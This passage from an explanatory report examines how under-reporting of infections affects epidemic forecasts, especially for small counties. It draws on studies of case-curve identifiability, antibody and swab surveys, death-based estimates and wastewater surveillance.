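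The table shows average relative errors, apparently in per cent, for counties with fewer older residents and counties with more. Cai measured the errors against the original counts.

| Model | Fewer older residents, less under-reporting | More older residents, more under-reporting |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 52 | 72 |
| Cola-GNN | 90 | 78 |
| SIR-NN | 1,741 | 1,767 |

Cai concludes that under-reporting leads to larger relative errors, but the results don't establish this. The counties with more under-reporting also had far fewer cases, averaging 3.6 a day compared with 20.6. At those averages, Poisson variation alone would produce relative noise of 53% and 22%, respectively. We should therefore expect larger relative errors in the low-count group even without under-reporting, and Cai acknowledges that small denominators contribute to them. Cola-GNN had smaller relative errors in the group with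 more under-reporting, the opposite of what we would expect if under-reporting increased them.

The artificial under-reporting was also too mild and too regular to be a good test. It removed a fixed proportion of each county's cases, with no random variation, so growth rates stayed the same. The original and reduced counts differed by an average of only 0.4 cases a day in both groups. ARIMA's relative errors were almost identical whether Cai compared its forecasts with the original or the reduced counts.

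Most importantly, Cai did not train the models on the original counts, so there is nothing to compare the results with. A better experiment would start with a large county's record, delete cases at random until the counts were as low as a small county's, and train the same model on both versions. Forecasters could then see how much the missing cases alone worsened the forecasts.

### Pooling data when regions report different shares

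Pooling can make up for a noisy local record, but it works less well when ρ differs between regions. In the earlier example of partial pooling, the shared rate was 20 reported cases per 100,000 people a week and had the weight of 50,000 person-weeks of data. Suppose the county's residents catch the disease as often as everyone else, but ρ is 0.1 there and 0.2 elsewhere. The county's true rate of reported cases is then 10 per 100,000, and it will report two cases in four weeks on average. The pooled estimate would be

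(10 + 2) / (50,000 + 20,000)

or about 17 per 100,000, which is 71% too high. Over many such four-week periods, the typical error of the pooled estimate is 7.4 per 100,000, slightly more than the 7.1 from using the county's own data alone. The difference in ρ has cancelled out the whole benefit of pooling.

Whether the county's rate is low because of less testing or less disease matters when comparing infections, but not when forecasting reported cases. If a health department assumed a ρ of 0.2 everywhere, it would conclude from the county's reported cases that the disease was half as common there as elsewhere, and might send help to other places.

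Models trained on many regions avoid part of this problem if each region's counts are divided by their usual size, which removes a constant difference in ρ along with the difference in population. But this can't recover the information lost when cases are missed at random. In the example with waves, a model trained mostly on cities would learn a slope of about 0.78. If the county, which averages one case a week, then reported three, the model would forecast 2.6 for the following week. With the slope of 0.16 that suits the county, the forecast would be 1.3. After a chance cluster of cases, the model would forecast high counts as if a wave were starting. Modellers can reduce this error by including each region's usual count among the inputs, so that the model can learn to respond less to changes in small counts.

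A study of Colombia's first COVID-19 wave shows how assuming a common ρ can cause errors. In *Estimating and forecasting the burden and spread of Colombia's SARS-CoV2 first wave*, Cascante-Vega, Cordovez and Santos-Vega (2022) used a compartmental model that linked municipalities through travel data. They let ρ change over time but assumed it was the same throughout the country. They estimated ρ at 34% before the first lockdown, 26% during it and 30% afterwards.

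The model predicted too many deaths in Medellín, the country's second-largest city. When the researchers fitted a model to Medellín alone, its ρ differed substantially from the national figure, and they attribute the excess mainly to this difference. We would expect this overestimate if Medellín reported an unusually large share of its infections. If a city reports 1,000 cases, a ρ of 0.3 implies about 3,300 infections, while a ρ of 0.6 implies about 1,700 and so half as many deaths. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because the model for Medellín also left out travel, and the risk of death per infection may have differed between cities.

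Small places rarely have enough data for the obvious remedy, which is to estimate ρ separately for each place. Cascante-Vega and colleagues could make forecasts only for municipalities with at least 50 deaths. If 0.5% of infected people die, 50 deaths correspond to about 10,000 infections. A county of 5,000 people would not reach that number of infections even if every resident caught the disease once.

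## Measuring hidden infections, and whether it improves forecasts

To estimate ρ, researchers need to estimate how many people were infected, including those who were never counted. They have tried to do this from the shape of the case curve and from outside evidence, such as blood tests for antibodies, swab tests of random samples, deaths, and virus levels in sewage.

### What the shape of a case curve reveals

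Suppose a new disease reaches the city of 1,000,000, where nobody is immune, and R starts at 1.5. The health department doesn't know whether ρ is 0.1 or 0.5. The table shows how far R would fall as people became immune.

| Cases reported so far | Infected so far, ρ = 0.1 | R, ρ = 0.1 | Infected so far, ρ = 0.5 | R, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.49 | 0.2% | 1.50 |
| 20,000 | 20% | 1.20 | 4% | 1.44 |

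After 1,000 reported cases, R is almost the same for both values, so the case curve fits many infections with a low ρ and few infections with a high ρ about equally well. At this stage ρ is not identifiable, meaning that the data can't single out one value. After 20,000 reported cases, immunity has begun to slow the spread, and the two values of ρ lead to clearly different forecasts. If the city reported 2,000 cases in the latest generation of infections, it should report about 2,400 in the next with a ρ of 0.1 and 2,880 with a ρ of 0.5.

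At the same stage, the county of 5,000 would have reported 100 cases in total, perhaps 10 of them in the latest generation. It should then report about 12 or 14 in the next, and chance could easily account for that difference. Many outbreaks in small places also die out long before a fifth of the residents have caught the disease.

*A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (Trejo and Hengartner, 2022) uses the effect of immunity to estimate ρ in eight countries in the Americas. Its estimates, based on daily case counts from January 2020 to May 2021, are 0.3 to 0.6 for the United States and 0.2 to 0.4 for Brazil. It assumes that ρ is constant and that recovery times are known and are the same for reported and unreported infections. The first assumption is doubtful because testing expanded so much over the period. The US range is also well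 above the 22.4% that Chitwood and colleagues estimated for 2020 from cases and deaths, although the two periods differ.

Restrictions are a further problem because a lockdown can flatten a case curve much as immunity does. Srivastava and Prasanna therefore used only data from the months of social distancing in 2020, when they could treat transmission rates as stable. Even then, they could set only an upper limit on infections, because completely isolating part of the population has the same effect on the curve as lowering ρ. A ρ of 0.2 with half the population isolated produces the same reported cases as a ρ of 0.1 with nobody isolated. Their limits were loose, at 35 times the reported number of cases in New York and 29 times in New Jersey.

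If some people are already immune when an epidemic starts, even a complete and perfectly accurate case curve may not show how many people were infected. Suppose nobody is immune, each infected person initially infects two others, and ρ, the fraction of infections reported, is 0.1. The reported cases would be identical if half the population was already immune, each infected person would infect four others in a population without immunity, and ρ was 0.2. But twice as many people would catch the disease in the first epidemic. Trejo and Hengartner could avoid this problem because COVID-19 was new. Forecasters of influenza, or of COVID-19 today, can't assume that everyone starts out susceptible.

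Pant, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving parameter uncertainty in SIR models through population-level serological surveillance*, used simulated epidemics to study this ambiguity and the errors that result from ignoring under-ascertainment. In one test, they fitted a model to counts that included only one in 50 of the people currently infectious, and treated those counts as complete. The fitted curve was within 2% of the counts, but the estimated recovery rate was wrong by about 1,000%, the transmission rate by 500% and the initial R by 50%. When their model included ρ as an unknown constant, they could accurately estimate R over the course of the epidemic from reported cases alone, because a constant ρ cancels out of such estimates.

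Some early models simply assumed a number of hidden infections. Lawson and Kim (2021), in *Space-time covid-19 Bayesian SIR modeling in South Carolina*, modelled daily cases in the state's counties and added an unobserved asymptomatic group, set at a fixed proportion of the symptomatic cases. A proportion of 50% fitted slightly better than 25% for January to April 2020, but 25% fitted better for April to June. This is weak evidence about the true proportion, because multiplying every county's infections by a constant has the same effect in their equation as changing the transmission rate. The proportion could therefore affect the fit only through the number of susceptible people, which had barely changed. Lawson and Kim predicted only one day ahead, and their ranges were wide for several of the more populous counties.

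### Antibody surveys and random swab tests

An antibody survey tests blood samples for signs of past infection. Antibodies usually appear about two weeks after infection, so a survey estimates how many people had caught the disease up to about two weeks earlier. Antibodies can fade later, so a survey can miss some older infections.

In the simulations by Pant and colleagues, adding one survey to the case counts removed most of the ambiguity about ρ, even with 40% random error in the case counts and 10% in the survey. The survey's timing mattered little, but if the survey underestimated past infections by 10% to 30%, the other estimates were wrong too. Because the researchers used case counts from the whole epidemic, including the decline, and kept ρ constant, their results are better evidence about reconstructing a past epidemic than about forecasting one in progress.

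A survey in a small county would be much less precise. Suppose a county of 5,000 people tests 200 randomly chosen residents and 10 of them, or 5%, have antibodies. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/200), or 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 8%, or 100 to 400 past infections. If the county has reported 50 cases, ρ could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.5.

Imperfect tests add to the uncertainty. Pant and colleagues cite COVID-19 antibody tests that detect 85–95% of past infections and correctly give a negative result for 95–99% of people who were never infected. Suppose a test detects 90% of past infections and is correctly negative for 97% of people who were never infected. If 5% of people had been infected, a survey of 200 would produce about nine true positives and six false ones. Correcting for these errors widens the interval to about 1% to 9%, even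 if the error rates are known exactly.

The precision of an infection survey depends far more on the number of people tested than on the size of the population. Pant and colleagues estimate that 1,000 tests, at a total cost of $69,000, are enough to measure past infection in a population of a million if more than 2% have been infected. A county of 5,000 would need about 830 tests for the same precision. At the same cost per test, the county would spend more than $11 per resident, compared with about 7 cents in the larger population.

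Swab tests of a random sample measure how many people are infected now, with little delay beyond collecting and analysing the samples. They detect infections without symptoms, but current infections are much rarer than past ones. If the county has five new infections a week and people test positive for two weeks, about 10 of its 5,000 residents would test positive at any time. A random sample of 200 would miss all of them two times in three, and the county would have to test about 1,300 residents for a 95% chance of including at least one. At the same prevalence, the city could test 20,000 people, only 2% of its residents, and find about 40 infections, enough to estimate prevalence to within about 30%.

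### Deaths and hospital admissions

Deaths are harder to miss than mild infections. *Reconstructing the early global dynamics of under-ascertained COVID-19 cases and infections* (Russell, Golding and colleagues, 2020) used deaths to estimate the share of symptomatic infections that each country reported. Earlier research suggested that about 1.4% of people with symptoms died. If a country's deaths were 7% of its reported cases, after adjustment for the delay between report and death, it had presumably reported about a fifth (1.4/7) of its symptomatic infections.

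For March 2020, the estimated share of symptomatic infections that were reported ranged from 2.4% in Bangladesh to almost 100% in Chile. In many countries the share fell as the first wave peaked, so reported cases grew more slowly than infections. During two weeks in March, the United Kingdom reported only 3% to 10% of its symptomatic infections, even though it carried out 80 tests for each new case, compared with a European average of 27.

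The main analysis assumed that deaths were counted accurately and that the risk of death was the same in every country, even though their populations differ in age. If deaths are missing, the method overestimates the share of infections reported. For Peru's peak in June 2020, it implied that the official count included nearly every symptomatic case, although the country had many excess deaths that did not appear in its COVID-19 figures.

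When Russell and colleagues compared their results with antibody surveys, every survey estimate except Denmark's fell within their 95% intervals. The agreement is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because they allowed the asymptomatic share to be anywhere from 10% to 70% when converting symptomatic cases into infections, which widened the intervals.

This method is of little use in small places. Russell and colleagues included only countries with more than ten deaths. In a county of 5,000, ten deaths at a fatality risk of 1.4% would mean about 700 symptomatic infections, or one resident in seven. Even then, the expected number of deaths could be anywhere from about 5 to 18, so the estimated share reported could vary almost fourfold. Deaths also occur weeks after infection, so the estimate describes an earlier stage of the epidemic.

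Hospital admissions are more common than deaths and happen sooner. But to estimate infections from them, researchers must know what share of infected people need hospital care. Pant and colleagues point out that estimates of this share often depend on the same incomplete case counts.

### Wastewater

Sewage contains virus from infected people whether or not they have symptoms or take a test. The concentration of virus depends on how many people are infected or have recently recovered, how much virus each person sheds, and how much rain dilutes the sewage. Sewage data are therefore more useful for following trends than for counting infections.

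Wastewater data can also help show when ρ changes. If virus levels stay flat while reported cases rise by half, wider testing is a likely explanation. *Statistical Relationship Between Wastewater Data and Case Notifications for COVID-19 Surveillance* (Haraguchi, 2025) compared virus levels with reported cases in 107 US counties from July 2020 to March 2023. From early 2022, a given virus level corresponded to fewer and fewer reported cases, probably because people were reporting fewer of their infections. New variants and growing immunity may also have changed how much virus people shed, so the ratio of reported cases to virus levels can't directly measure ρ.

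Cases estimated from wastewater followed reported cases closely in most of these counties, with a median correlation of 0.90, although this measures the fit to past data, not the accuracy of forecasts. The fit was worse in smaller and more rural counties. When Haraguchi included population and urbanisation in the same regression, neither had a statistically significant effect, so the study can't separate their effects. Case counts are also noisier in small counties, so the poorer fit doesn't prove that the wastewater data were worse there.

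Wastewater data are still probably noisier in small places, because some infected people shed far more virus than others. If each person sheds virus for two weeks, 10 people are currently infected in the county and 2,000 in the city. If the standard deviation of the amount shed per person is twice the average, the relative noise in the total is 63% for the county and 4.5% for the city.

*The Signal is Not Flushed Away* (Goldstein, Parker and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating R from wastewater in small populations. The method was tested on simulated outbreaks among 1,000 or fewer people who shed different amounts of virus, then applied to college dormitories. Models that allowed for chance in transmission were less biased than models that tracked only averages, and less likely to show large changes in R that had not happened.

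Even small sewer systems can provide useful data. *Wastewater Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Rural Kentucky, 2021–2023* examined ten treatment plants serving 2,430 to 35,575 customers. Virus levels correlated significantly with the county's reported cases at seven of them. But many rural homes are not connected to a sewer. According to *Addressing gaps in surveillance*, about half of North Carolina's residents use septic systems, so wastewater monitoring probably misses them.

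Wastewater can also provide early warning if the results arrive in time. *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany* (Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues, 2025) found that virus levels correlated best with hospital admissions about eight days later, though the exact lead was uncertain. *EpiFlow* reports that wastewater results in Virginia were sometimes one or two weeks late, which could eliminate that lead.

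### Tests of forecasts with wastewater data

Whether wastewater data improves forecasts depends on what it adds to the data forecasters already have. Radermacher and colleagues forecast Germany's hospital admissions over the next seven days, using data from June 2022 to the end of 2023. The table gives the average percentage errors.

| Model | Without wastewater | With wastewater |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.8% | 5.4% |
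| Ridge regression | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Linear regression | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Random forest | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| XGBoost | 8.7% | 7.3% |

The two methods based on decision trees, random forest and XGBoost, had lower errors with wastewater data, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The best model used admissions alone, and adding wastewater also made its prediction intervals score worse. Radermacher and colleagues suggest that wastewater and admissions data contain largely the same information. The admissions data were also seven-day averages, so forecasts for the first few days overlapped with days already in the data, which left little room for improvement. Adding regional data from six German states didn't improve the national forecasts either.

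A random forest that used only wastewater data had an error of 6.7%, about the same as one that also used hospital admissions. Forecasts from wastewater alone could therefore be valuable where hospitals report late or not at all. The wastewater-only model was still less accurate than an ARIMA model that used only admissions. This is consistent with a prediction by Olesen, a CDC modeller, in the talk *Lessons from wastewater* (2023) that forecasts of admissions from wastewater alone would not demonstrably beat a person looking at the trend in admissions.

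The results from Virginia are more positive. *EpiFlow* forecast weekly COVID-19 admissions for the state and its five health regions. The table shows how often the 95% intervals for forecasts made four weeks ahead contained the actual number. ARIMAX is an ARIMA model with wastewater as an extra input, and the vector autoregression predicts admissions and virus levels from recent values of both.

| Phase | Forecasts | ARIMA, no wastewater | ARIMAX, with wastewater | Vector autoregression, with wastewater |
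|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 167 | 43% | 44% | 66% |
| Decline | 225 | 56% | 43% | 73% |
| Plateau | 28 | 64% | 32% | 82% |

The vector autoregression's intervals were better in every phase, though still too narrow. It also scored better overall than ARIMA, even with a simulated delay of one or two weeks in the wastewater data. But adding wastewater data to ARIMA, which produces the more similar model ARIMAX, made almost no difference in surges and worsened coverage at other times. Part of the vector autoregression's advantage may therefore come from the type of model and not from the wastewater data.

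These German and Virginian forecasts cover populations far larger than a small county. *Retrospective Forecasting of COVID-19 Hospitalizations in New York State* (Gorin, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested a compartmental model with and without wastewater data from 2023 and 2024, for counties as well as the whole state. For the state, wastewater data improved forecasts at every horizon from one to eight weeks. Without the data, the forecasts were often too high and predicted surges that never came. For the counties, wastewater data improved some forecasts and made others worse. The study has not yet established which county characteristics explain this difference, so its preliminary results don't show whether small counties gained less than large ones.

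Other local results are equally uneven. *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring*, a review, describes a study by Lai and colleagues that predicted COVID-19 cases from wastewater and environmental data. The predictions improved on a simple baseline by 21% at one site and negligibly at the other. *EpiFlow* cites a more encouraging study by Meadows and colleagues of five rural communities and a small city in Idaho. Their model predicted Omicron outbreaks between 0 and 11 days before the first signs in reported cases. Detecting an outbreak early is useful, but it is a different task from predicting weekly cases or admissions.

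CDC's *Bayesian generative modeling for heterogeneous wastewater data applied to COVID-19 forecasting* describes the agency's live state forecasts from February to April 2024. If a state had no recent wastewater data, or the data seemed unreliable, the team used a model based on hospital admissions alone. Small places with a single treatment plant would probably need this fallback more often.

### Better estimates of infection and better forecasts of cases

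A better estimate of ρ, the fraction of infections that are reported, can leave a forecast of reported cases almost unchanged, because a constant ρ doesn't affect the growth rate of the counts. It is more likely to help when immunity is about to slow the spread or when ρ is changing. Even then, a forecaster has to predict what ρ will be next week. Wastewater data might show that a recent rise in cases came from wider testing, but they can't be used to predict whether the health department will open more test sites.

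In a small county with ten infections a week and a reporting probability ρ of 0.06, more than half of the weeks would have no reported cases even though people were infected. If a wastewater sample detected the virus, the best single forecast of next week's reported cases would still be zero, but the health department would have good reason to start testing people.
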